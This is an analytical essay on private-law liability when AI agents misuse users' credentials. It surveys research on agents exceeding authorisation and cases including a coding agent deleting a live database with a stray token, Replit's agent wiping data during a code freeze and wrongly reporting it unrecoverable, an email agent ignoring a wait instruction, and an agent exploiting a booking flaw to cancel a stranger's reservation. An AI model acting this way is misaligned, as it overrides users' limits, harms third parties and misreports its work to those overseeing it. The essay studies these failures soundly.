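# Who bears the loss when an AI agent misuses authority its user gave it

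## The parties, the authority and the kinds of loss

An AI agent is software that uses a model, now usually a large language model, to choose and carry out steps towards a goal. To act inside somebody's accounts, it needs a credential that makes outside services accept its actions, such as a password, access token, key or payment card. People and firms hand these over so that agents can write code, book classes, buy goods or sort files. Some of those agents have done damage that nobody intended. Who should bear the loss is a question of private law, the rules on claims between people and companies.

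Suppose Mara runs a small picture archive from a cloud storage account. She subscribes to an AI agent, gives it the account password and asks it to delete duplicate files. Overnight, the agent also deletes a folder of original scans, and Mara loses several years of work. Mara had let a local historian store scans of some family letters in the account for free. The historian, who has never heard of the agent, loses the only scans of those letters.

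### Who has a contract with whom

Mara is the user, the person who gives the AI agent its task and its credential. The agent vendor is the company that built the product she subscribed to. The model inside that product may come from another company, the model provider. Gabison and Xian (2025) mapped this market in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* and found that sellers of agents largely buy their models or derive them from open-source projects. The storage company is the platform, the outside service that honours the credential. The historian is a third party, someone who suffers harm and has no contract about the agent with the user, the vendor or the model provider.

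| Parties | Contract between them | What it usually covers |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent vendor | Terms of use, or a negotiated subscription | Permitted uses, warnings, who bears losses |
| Agent vendor and model provider | Terms for access to the model, unless one company is both | Permitted uses, limits on what either can recover |
| User and platform | Account terms | Who may log in, and who answers for what happens under the login |
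| User and model provider | Usually none, unless the provider also sells the agent | |
| Agent vendor and platform | Often none | |
| Third party and any of the others | None about the agent | |

A contract ordinarily binds only the people who made it, and only they can enforce it. Lawyers call this privity. Mara's terms with the vendor may settle whether she gets anything for her scans, but they give the historian no rights.

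The parties also differ in what they could have done to prevent the loss. The fullest account of this is *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body. It records discussions among more than twenty members of the legal community whom IMDA brought together in the spring of 2026. The paper reports that most members thought existing law could handle many of the cases, though the group included people from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

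According to the group's map, the model provider trains the model, tests it and builds in guardrails, but sees little of how people will use it. The vendor picks the tools, writes the standing instructions and decides when the agent must stop and ask. The user sets the goal, words the request and may or may not supervise the work. Each of these parties knows more about the particular task than the one before and has less control over how the model behaves, while the historian has almost no knowledge of the task and almost no control over the model.

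### What the password permits and what the user meant

Mara's password lets anyone who types it delete everything in the account, but she meant the agent to delete only duplicates. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) distinguishes technical permission, which means that the platform will not stop an action, from organisational delegation, which means that someone assigned the work. Software enforces the permission, while only instructions, review and convention enforce the delegation. The instructions assign only some of the actions the system permits, and a violation is any other permitted action that changes something. Kanchi compares violations to an engineer with access to live systems restarting another team's service without being asked, which is an unauthorised change even though nothing blocked it.

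Kanchi argues against shrinking P to match D, because assignments change by the hour while permissions change slowly, and no organisation reissues its access rules for every task. This is a fair description of a large company but is less persuasive for one user with one account. Many services offer read-only tokens or cards with a spending limit, and a user who could have used one but gave out the master password instead will find it harder to shift the whole loss to somebody else.

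The boundary of D is hard to identify because users set it in ordinary language. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases in which an AI agent overstepped. It records each case as an instruction, a test for whether the agent finished the job, and a list of actions outside the assignment. In one case, the user wants help with a compilation error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply there containing sensitive code, then reports the correct fix.

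The team built 286 tasks from these cases and ran them with four models in three agent frameworks. The agent exceeded its authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and in most of those it also completed the task. On paired tasks, ordinary pressures led to overstepping more often than malicious injections did (23.5% of runs versus 17.6%). Every task contained a known temptation, so the team goes too far in saying that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised.

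For liability, how often an agent oversteps its authority matters less than who could have reduced that rate. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents harmless chores, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some live passwords. Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped when the request spelled out what the user consented to, but it did so in 17.1% of runs on the same scenarios without that statement. Product design mattered even more. Three products with permissive defaults overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7% of runs, compared with 0.2 to 4.5% for OpenHands, which asks before it continues. A user can therefore reduce the risk by adding a paragraph about what they consent to, while a vendor can reduce it for every customer by changing a default.

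Using a more capable model may not reduce overstepping. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a tempting shortcut that the user had not authorised. The most capable models took the shortcut in 43 to 61% of runs. Weaker models took it less often, partly because they got less done. But Zhang and colleagues found no link between how often a configuration finished its tasks and how often it overstepped, so it is unclear whether capability affects overstepping.

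Another result from Cao and colleagues is more useful to a claimant. On 86% of the tasks they analysed, at least one run did the job without overstepping. This suggests that most of the overstepping was avoidable, although when people checked 20 of the tasks by hand, they judged the proper route workable in only 70% of them.

### Four ways to depart from the user's wishes

An AI agent can do the task badly. Mara asks the agent to delete duplicate files, but it compares the files wrongly and deletes originals too. Deleting files was the job, so it would be odd to say the agent exceeded its authority.

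The agent can also break an instruction while using the credential it got for the task. Mara tells it to leave the folder marked "originals" alone, but her password also opens that folder, and the agent deletes the folder.

Bad work is harder to distinguish from a broken instruction than these examples suggest, because users leave most of their prohibitions unsaid. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes an arrangement in which the human controls the "what" and the agent the "how". Yao's leading example is a case the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed him to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). A payment of that size was not part of the task of getting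 him into Davos. Yet Yao concedes that the scope of an authority can be read either way when a user approves broad outreach but has only meetings in mind.

Third, the agent may use a credential it found. Suppose Mara's password opens a single folder, but an old text file in that folder contains an administrator's key. The agent uses the key to delete files elsewhere, and the platform accepts the key as it would from anyone. Mara never gave the agent that key, though she may have left it where the agent could find it.

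Finally, the agent can exploit a flaw in the platform, as in the hypothetical that IMDA's group discussed at greatest length. Alice asks her AI agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Her details are in a document on a cloud service, which is down for maintenance. She has told the agent to check with her before any high-impact step, but she is asleep and the class may fill up. The agent hacks into the service's servers to get the document, and in doing so makes other customers' files public. Some of those customers later lose money to identity theft.

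Bad work and broken instructions are the central cases in deciding who should bear the loss, because in both the user gave the agent the authority it misused. Found credentials and platform flaws are borderline cases, because the user supplied the task but the agent got the means elsewhere. That weakens the case against the user and makes whoever left the credentials or the flaw another candidate to bear the loss. Attackers who hijack an agent, and harm that agents do in laboratories' own tests, raise different questions and fall outside this question.

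### Whose loss, and what kind

Mara chose the agent, worded the task and stood to gain from it, and she has a contract with the vendor. Leaving her to bear her own loss may be harsh or reasonable, depending on what the vendor told her and what she could have done. The historian had no part in those choices, so leaving the historian's loss uncompensated would make a stranger bear the harm from a task done for Mara's convenience.

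The historian's loss can become Mara's. If the historian sues Mara and wins, Mara will have to pay damages and will try to recover the money from the vendor. Her contract may include an indemnity, a promise to cover such claims, or she may seek contribution, a claim by someone who has paid the victim against others who share responsibility.

The type of harm also matters. An AI agent that controls machinery can injure people or damage property. One that holds a password or a card mostly causes pure economic loss, which is financial loss without personal injury or property damage, such as an unwanted purchase or a day's missed sales. Deleted files are harder to classify, because nothing tangible was damaged but their owner has lost more than money.

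Courts in many common-law countries hesitate to let strangers sue for purely financial loss because they fear endless claims. *Can AI be sued*, by the law firm Bristows, summarises a draft statement on English law and reports that the negligence analysis is essentially the same for physical and economic loss. Even so, a claimant who has lost only money often fares worse. In Alice's case, IMDA's group doubted that the vendor had a close enough relationship with the strangers whose data leaked to owe them a duty of care, since that would nearly amount to owing one to the whole world.

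### Agency, tort and contract

None of these claimants can sue the AI agent itself, because only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, can owe a duty, appear as a defendant or pay damages. Liability therefore has to go "upstream" to such a person, as an article in Solicitors Journal puts it, and the difficulty is deciding which one. Yao points to a California statute, AB 316, that stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a defence in itself.

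Under agency law, one person, the legal agent, can act for another, the principal, so that the legal agent's dealings bind the principal. The American Law Institute's definition, which Zhang and colleagues quote, requires both sides to consent. Software cannot consent, so an AI agent is not a legal agent in the strict sense. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this may matter little in practice, because a court would probably treat the system as the instrument of the organisation that configured it and gave it credentials, and hold that organisation bound by the system's actions.

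Tort law deals with civil wrongs other than breaches of contract, and a stranger like the historian will usually have to rely on it. Most tort claims are for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care owed to the person harmed. Strict liability, which the makers of defective products bear in many countries, needs no proof of carelessness. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's wrong without being at fault. This fits AI agents poorly, because an agent is not a legal person whose wrong the employer could answer for. But British consumer law has a similar effect to vicarious liability. The government's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, says that businesses are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if someone else designed it.

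If nobody was careless and no strict liability rule applies, the victim bears the loss. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group whose statements on English law carry weight but do not bind courts, accepted this in July 2026. According to Freshfields' summary, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the risk of harm then "lies where it falls". The taskforce did not expect this to be the usual outcome. It thought a developer or deployer was highly likely to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

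The parties can decide by contract beforehand who will pay for a loss. They can promise a standard of performance, agree an indemnity or cap one side's liability to the other. These terms tend to favour the party with more bargaining power. Members of IMDA's group worried that each company in the chain would disclaim responsibility until the end user bore the whole risk, and they noted that statutes in Singapore and elsewhere already limit such terms.

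### What the rules are for

The first aim of liability is compensation, which restores the victim, as nearly as money can, to their position before the loss. Another aim is deterrence, which is meant to prevent future losses. If the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, is liable, that party has a reason to prevent it in future. Gabison and Xian use this argument in favour of making providers liable, since users often cannot tell whether an agent has a defect and could not repair one if they found it.

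*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of AI agents that act on platforms, reaches a similar principle but states that its model does not yield a single liability rule. The tests by Qu and colleagues suggest why such a rule is hard to find. A clearer request and a more cautious default both reduced overstepping, and which is less burdensome depends on how many users there are and how well they understand the danger.

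Fairness depends partly on who was at fault and partly on who gains from the agent's work. Certainty also matters, because people who know the rule can insure, set a price or choose not to give the agent their password. A rule that makes companies pay for every loss may keep useful products off the market.

Strict liability serves some of these aims but works against others. Supporters in IMDA's group liked that victims would be compensated without a long dispute over training data, system design and prompts. Opponents objected that it would treat a vendor that had tested its agent the same as one that had not, and would give users less reason to be careful. Supporters replied that a company that sells a product it knows is unpredictable should pay for the harm even if it was careful.

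## Agents that deleted their own users' data

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS deleted the company's live database, using a token that nobody had given it for the job. PocketOS is a small American company whose software runs car rental businesses, including their reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, made by the American company Anysphere and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS was the user, and the platform was Railway, the cloud host that stored the database. The rental businesses that depended on the data were third parties.

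### The deletion, step by step

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted the main account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X about thirty hours after the deletion. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its system, when it found that a login credential did not match what the system expected. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway.

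The agent needed a token to do that, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token only to add and remove web domains for PocketOS's services. But Railway's API, the interface through which other programs send it commands, accepted the token for every operation, including deleting volumes.

The agent then sent one web request containing the token, the identifier of a volume and the name of the operation, "volumeDelete". Railway's system accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume, which held live data. It did not ask for confirmation. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

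Railway's backups of the volume were lost too because, Crane wrote, Railway stored them in the same volume. PocketOS restored its service from the newest copy it could still reach, which was three months old, so its customers were missing three months of records. On Saturday morning, car rental businesses no longer had any record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

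PocketOS was without its recent data until Sunday, about two days after the deletion, though the repair itself may have taken only half an hour. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), a report for ABC News, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper also said 30 minutes, counting from when he connected with Crane. But Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and Cooper had replied there that the deletion should not have been possible. Crane quotes this reply in a post but later in the same post complains that Cooper had not responded publicly, which is hard to reconcile.

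### What the evidence supports

Crane writes that the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, so the date was 24 April. Other reports suggest later dates. Leib calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday 25 April, the date of Crane's post. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of incidents, is dated 27 April.

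The OECD entry also describes a 30-hour outage, but 30 hours is how long Crane had been waiting for an answer from Railway when he wrote. By then his customers were already working again from the old backup, so the full outage was shorter than that, though the gap in their records lasted longer.

In Railway's public account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirmed the details that the company's own systems could record: the request, the token's account-wide powers and the immediate deletion. Railway could not see into PocketOS's computers, so the routine task, the credential mismatch, the unrelated file and the safety rules in Cursor's settings rest on Crane's word. Abdelwahab repeated some of these details, presumably from Crane.

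It is harder to establish why the agent deleted the data. Crane asked it afterwards and published its answer as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed checks it had not made. This is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its conduct whether or not the explanation is accurate. A log of the agent's commands and intermediate output would be better evidence.

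Crane also took the text as an admission that the agent had broken all of its safety rules. One rule quoted in the text bans destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Deleting a volume on Railway is not a git command, since git is a tool for tracking versions of code. Another rule, never to guess, is broad enough to cover what happened. PocketOS's instructions plainly discouraged such an act, but it is less clear that any of them specifically prohibited it.

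Two missing facts could change how much of the loss PocketOS should bear. Crane does not say whether the company had set Cursor to run commands without approval. If so, PocketOS had switched off the check most likely to have prevented the deletion. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how a task in the test environment led the agent to the live volume's identifier. The agent's text raises the possibility that the two environments shared a volume, in which case PocketOS would have set them up that way.

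### The precautions open to each company

| Company | What it controlled | A cheap precaution |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Which token it created, where it kept the token, its own backups | Keep the token out of files the agent could read, and copy the database regularly to another host |
| Cursor | Which commands the agent could run without asking | Require approval for any command that deletes something on an outside service |
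| Anthropic | The model's training and testing, and its advice to vendors | Warn vendors that the model used stray tokens, and share the instructions that reduced this |
| Railway | What each token could do, how deletion worked, where backups went | Give deletions through the API the same delay as deletions through the dashboard |

Railway's precaution is the easiest to judge, because the company had already built it. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the web page for managing an account, had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. By 28 April, four days after the incident, Railway had extended the 48-hour delay to the API, so the change cannot have been very expensive.

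American federal courts do not accept a repair made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence. PocketOS would hardly need that proof, since Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions before the accident, which shows that Railway knew customers delete things by mistake. Abdelwahab said the API deleted data immediately because automated scripts rely on it to carry out commands as soon as they arrive. That is a good reason not to ask a script to type "DELETE", but a weaker reason to make the deletion irreversible.

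The two companies disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, and that the right scope had been available. He conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave PocketOS more access than it needed.

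But these limits mostly restrict where a token works, and the problem here was what the token could do. PocketOS presumably needed to change domains on its live system, and a token limited to that system would probably still have been able to delete the live volume. Railway did offer finer permissions through OAuth, which lets one service act on another for a user, but it designed that option for outside apps. Replies in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread that the customer sungkhum started on Railway's forum, made two complaints that seem fair. One reply blamed PocketOS for leaving a live key in a random file, and others asked for narrower tokens.

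PocketOS's main precaution would have been to keep a nightly copy on another host, which would have reduced the missing data from three months to a day. This required no knowledge of Railway's tokens. Crane himself cites a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, though he calls the warning buried.

The case against Cursor depends partly on what it promised. Crane quotes its documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands from altering or destroying live systems. Even a filter that only looked for the word "delete" in outgoing requests would have caught this one, though it would miss many others and interrupt a lot of harmless work. Crane also reports earlier failures, including a critical bug that a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025 after an agent kept running commands even though the user had told it not to run anything.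 If that is right, Cursor had known for months that its restrictions could fail, and would find it hard to argue that it couldn't have foreseen this kind of accident.

Asking for approval is easy to build but interrupts users. Anthropic's coding agent asked by default before every file write and every command, so nobody could start a long task and walk away, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Some developers switched the checks off altogether. Anthropic then added a classifier, a program that examines each action before it runs and blocks destructive ones. It later made this the default on most of its plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The vendor's choice of default mattered a good deal in Qu and colleagues' tests.

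Anthropic had seen Claude Opus 4.6 take tokens in much the same way before releasing it. The model's February 2026 system card, a report on pre-release testing, describes an employee who asked it to submit a code change on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model had no GitHub login. Instead of asking for one, it searched an internal system, found a misplaced token belonging to someone else and used it. In another case, it found a token for Slack, a workplace chat service, and posted a message from the user's account. Anthropic adjusted Claude Code in response and reported that better instructions fixed part of the problem in coding work.

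That helps a claimant show that Anthropic could foresee an agent using a stray token, but it also helps Anthropic, which had published the danger where Cursor could read about it. The card gave vendors less reason to worry about deleted databases than about stray tokens. Across more than a hundred coding scenarios, some of which involved wiping data volumes, Anthropic found Opus 4.6 more cautious than its predecessor.

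Better training can reduce the risk further. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, took destructive actions in 0.3% of runs in a simulated live system, a lower rate than any earlier model it tested. But training a new model is an expensive precaution, and the result comes from simulations that Anthropic designed itself.

### Who paid for the weekend

PocketOS and its customers bore most of the loss, which Crane did not quantify. He and the rental businesses spent a weekend on emergency work, and some of the newest subscribers were missing from the restored database while the payment company Stripe kept billing them. Crane expected that problem to take weeks to sort out, but Railway recovered the data the next day, which presumably spared him much of the work.

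Railway bore the cost of recovering the data. It had kept separate "disaster backups" at another site, and Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had only made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable, whereas Crane believed they were gone. The company now delays the deletion of backups as well as deletions through the API, and has promised to make it clearer what each token can do. It announced the new delay to all its customers on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), citing the incident as the reason.

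Railway's representatives described its responsibility somewhat differently. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old part of the API, wording that attributes the agent and the token to the customer. Abdelwahab's account comes closer to accepting some of the blame, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) interpreted it that way.

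At the end of April, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion, and ABC News had asked both companies for comment. None of the coverage from those days mentions a payment by either one.

Crane wrote on 25 April that PocketOS had contacted legal counsel. Press reports over the following days mention no lawsuit or settlement. Recovering the data removed the largest item of damages. The remaining losses were staff time and disrupted trade, which may not be worth a lawsuit even without the limits on liability in the companies' terms. Crane's mood also changed after the recovery. He wrote warmly of Railway and of working with it to improve its tools, and he told ABC News that he would go on using AI every day.

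The rental businesses were in a weaker position than PocketOS. Like the historian in Mara's case, they had no contract with the agent's suppliers, and without one, a mostly financial loss is hard to recover. Their obvious claim was against PocketOS, itself a small business that might not have been able to pay.

### Replit's code freeze

Replit sells a service in which an agent writes software from a description in ordinary language. The company also hosts the finished app and its database. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for the business software industry, spent several days building an app with the agent and posted about his progress on X.

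Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing without his permission. During the freeze, the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent did not need a stray token, because Replit's product normally gave it access to the database. It then reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it with Replit's rollback feature.

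Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund. Lemkin had earlier reported about $600 in charges on top of his subscription, which suggests the scale of any refund of fees. Such a refund does not pay for the customer's time, and it would not have come close to covering the loss of the database if the rollback had failed. Replit also began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, and said it was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

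### Summer Yue's inbox

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people run on their own computers, using whichever model they choose. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta, connected it to her email. She told it to suggest messages to delete or archive but to do nothing until she approved.

This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was far larger, and the amount of text triggered compaction, in which an agent replaces older parts of its working record with a summary to avoid running out of space. According to Yue, the summary left out her instruction to wait. The agent started clearing out her mail in bulk. She sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but they had no effect, and she had to run to the computer to shut the program down.

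By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. Much of this loss was probably reversible, because mail services usually keep trashed messages for some weeks. OpenClaw is free, so Yue had no fee to recover, and no company had sold her the agent. She described the episode as her own beginner's mistake.

Lemkin and Yue had each given their agent a direct instruction that would have prevented the loss if the agent had followed it, but neither instruction restricted what the agent was able to do. Yue's case also shows the limits of expecting a careful user to test an agent first. She did test hers, but the failure appeared only with an inbox larger than the one in her test.

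### Should whoever grants broad access bear the loss?

Some readers of Crane's post thought PocketOS alone was to blame because it had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

His critics have a reasonable argument. Only the user knows which tokens are on its computers and which data it cannot replace. The user also benefits from the agent's work, and would have less reason to secure its tokens and data if someone else always bore the loss. Amazon made a similar argument about its own staff after a 13-hour outage at AWS, its cloud business. According to Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions*, one of Amazon's AI tools had reportedly deleted a hosting environment. Amazon blamed human error and pointed to the employee's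 broader permissions. Amazon also sells AI tools, so it has an interest in that explanation, though the explanation may still be correct.

The argument is strongest when the user knowingly gives an agent access to something valuable. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped a finished season. Anyone who gives an unsupervised agent access to the only finished copy can foresee that the agent might delete it. Yue's case is similar because she knew that OpenClaw could delete her mail and relied on an instruction to prevent it.

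Crane's better reply was that PocketOS could not see how much access the token gave. He wrote that he would never have stored it had he known it could delete live volumes. Railway's concession about its token process supports him. Users cannot guard against a power they do not know about. Railway knew what the token could do and could have warned every customer who created one.

PocketOS's ignorance of the token's full powers justifies moving part of the loss to Railway, but it would be hard to justify moving all of it. Anyone holding a token that controls a company's web domains can take its site offline, so PocketOS had a reason to keep the token away from the agent even if it thought the token could do nothing else. Its ignorance also does not explain why its only usable backup was three months old.

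Cursor and Anthropic did not hide the token's powers, so a claim against them has to be based on the agent's conduct. The agent looked for a credential outside its task and used it for an act that nobody had requested. PocketOS might have expected an agent to make mistakes with the access it had, but it had less reason to expect the agent to search for more, particularly when the product's seller advertised guardrails. Anthropic's system card could support such a claim, but it could also weaken it, because a user who had read the card would have known that this model sometimes searched for access it had not been given.

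In Replit's case, the argument about granting access weighs against making the user bear the loss. Lemkin chose to use the product, but Replit had decided that its agent could reach the live database. Replit did not yet separate test data from live data automatically, so the narrower access that would have protected him was not the default. Because Replit supplied both the agent and the platform, it could fix both without anyone else's help. That may be part of why it offered a refund so quickly, while the companies in the PocketOS case could each blame another.

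Similar losses have continued. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Each widely reported case makes it harder for users and vendors to claim they did not know an agent might delete things. Users still depend largely on companies' disclosures to learn about a particular token or default setting.

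## The Melbourne gym booking: when a stranger bears the loss

In Melbourne, one gym member's AI agent cancelled another member's place at the top of a waiting list. Unlike PocketOS, Lemkin and Yue, the member who lost the place had not chosen to use an agent.

Andrew Bird, the agent's user, described the case in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* before Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported it on 10 August 2026, using only his first name. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the episode to 30 April, six days after PocketOS lost its database, and identifies the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. The gym's location comes from an AI-generated OECD summary, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026).

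### From fourth place to third

Bird was using OpenClaw, the free AI agent that had trashed or archived hundreds of Yue's emails. He wrote that he had given it permission to book gym classes because the popular ones filled up fast. The agent soon reported that it could book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed.

Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week. According to the ABC, whose account *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces in part, he asked whether it was possible to move him to the top. This is a paraphrase, and press reports do not give his exact words. The wording could matter, because asking whether something is possible is different from asking someone to do it.

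The agent replied that the booking system did not check whose reservation a user was cancelling. The agent had tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, so Bird was now third. He told the agent to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't. The system did check identity when someone joined a list, so only the stranger could rejoin, and would have to do so at the back.

Bird then had the agent draft an email telling the software company about the flaw, and approved it with "Yeah, send it". The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the fullest retelling of the ABC's report, adds that nobody appears to have contacted the stranger.

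Accounts disagree about the order of events. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) and Information Age say Bird asked his question before the agent cancelled the booking. The Next Web, citing the ABC, says the agent had already cancelled it, unprompted, when he asked. The agent's message is consistent with either order. If Bird asked first, the agent was trying to get him what he wanted in a way he had not approved. If the agent acted first, its only task was to book classes, not to remove other people from them.

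Nearly all the evidence comes from Bird. Information Age reported that many people doubted his account because he works for a company that sells AI products. The software company would not discuss its security with the ABC. But the story is plausible, because TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that when a security firm simulated the gym, the same model and agent cancelled another user's booking in two of ten runs.

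### Who owed the stranger a duty of care

The stranger had no contract about the agent with Bird or with anyone who supplied it, so a claim against any of them would probably be for negligence. IMDA's group set out the elements of negligence, which are broadly the same across common-law countries. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by taking too little care, and so caused a loss. The loss must not be too remote, meaning that harm of that type was reasonably foreseeable, and the claimant must prove its size. According to Mallesons' *Agentic AI*, an Australian law firm's guide from early 2026, Australian courts had not yet given specific guidance on liability for AI agents, so applying these elements to Bird's case involves some guesswork.

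To decide whether a duty exists, Singapore courts consider whether the defendant could foresee harm, how close the relationship was, and whether any policy reason counts against a duty. Harm was easy to foresee here, since anyone competing for places in a full class knows that somebody else may lose one. Bird's relationship with the stranger was also fairly close, because both were on the waiting list for the same class. A duty to the few people on that list would not expose him to the endless claims that courts fear.

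OpenClaw's maker had no connection with the gym. It is also unclear whom a claimant would sue, because OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation structure would keep the project independent (CGTN, 2026). Anthropic, the model provider, was just as distant from the stranger. IMDA's group considered the argument that such suppliers should still owe a duty because they intend people to use their products at scale and customers already expect them to keep those products secure. Some members also thought that a party with more control over an agent should keep in mind the people the agent could harm.

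The booking company had a closer connection to the stranger, since it ran the system that held the stranger's place in the queue. The gym's connection was closer still, because the stranger was presumably a paying member and might have a contract claim if the gym had promised to respect the order of the queue.

### What reasonable care would have meant

The booking company is also the easiest defendant to accuse of a breach. Its system checked identity when someone made a booking or joined a list, but not when someone cancelled, so the company knew how to build the missing check. Adding it would have protected members from dishonest people as well as from agents. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that AI had not created the flaw but had found it faster than a human would.

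That speed makes it harder to excuse a company for leaving a gap it hoped nobody would notice. Schneier expects AI systems to find and exploit any vulnerability that exists. The day after the ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber security agency, published a notice telling online services to take this danger into account and authenticate their users properly.

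Deciding what Bird should have done is harder. For a general-purpose agent marketed to the public, IMDA's group suggested judging users by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do, because dividing users by skill would be unwieldy. It added that courts could still adjust the standard to the person, as they do when they distinguish executive from non-executive directors. Bird is a software developer who works for an AI company, so a court might expect more of him than of a first-time user.

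Security researcher Florian Roth argued on X that Bird had asked for something no legitimate feature offered. According to The Next Web, Engadget asked whether Bird was supposed to specify that he wanted no hacking when he requested a gym class. Engadget's point is persuasive about the original task, because ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and most people would put booking a gym class in that category.

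Bird's question about the waiting list is harder to defend. By then, the agent had told him it could get around the gym's limit on advance bookings, so he had reason to suspect it would not follow the gym's other rules. A careful user might have told it to leave other people's bookings alone. Graham Barlow of TechRadar now ends every request with an instruction to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. This takes almost no effort, and Qu and colleagues found that explicitly stating the user's consent reduced overstepping.

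OpenClaw could have required approval by default. The agent waited for Bird's approval before emailing the software company, so asking him before cancelling a stranger's booking would not have been much of a burden. Steinberger told Information Age that the same thing could happen with any harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Even if he is right, a precaution can be reasonable when nobody in the industry takes it.

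The OpenClaw project had taken some care over security, fixing more than 40 vulnerabilities in February 2026, according to CGTN. These fixes make it harder for attackers to break into OpenClaw, but they do not stop the agent from exploiting vulnerabilities in other systems. Courts might also expect less of people who give software away than of a company that charges for it. Claw Times reports that OpenClaw's licence excludes the developers' liability, though the stranger never agreed to it.

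A claim against Anthropic would depend on what better training could have achieved by April. Steinberger said that the latest models from leading laboratories usually refuse such actions. If he is right, training can reduce the danger, but a claimant would still have to show that Anthropic could reasonably have given Opus 4.6 such training, or withheld the model until it had.

### Causation, foreseeability and proof

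To show causation, the stranger would ordinarily have to prove the loss would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. More than one party's carelessness can meet that test. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that the user's goal was the trigger, the AI's autonomy the accelerant and the broken authorisation the vulnerability. The missing check was plainly a cause, because the agent could not have cancelled the booking if the system had refused. It is less clear whether Bird's question was a cause. If the agent had already cancelled the booking when he asked, the question did not cause the loss, and a claim against him would have to rest on how he set up or supervised the agent.

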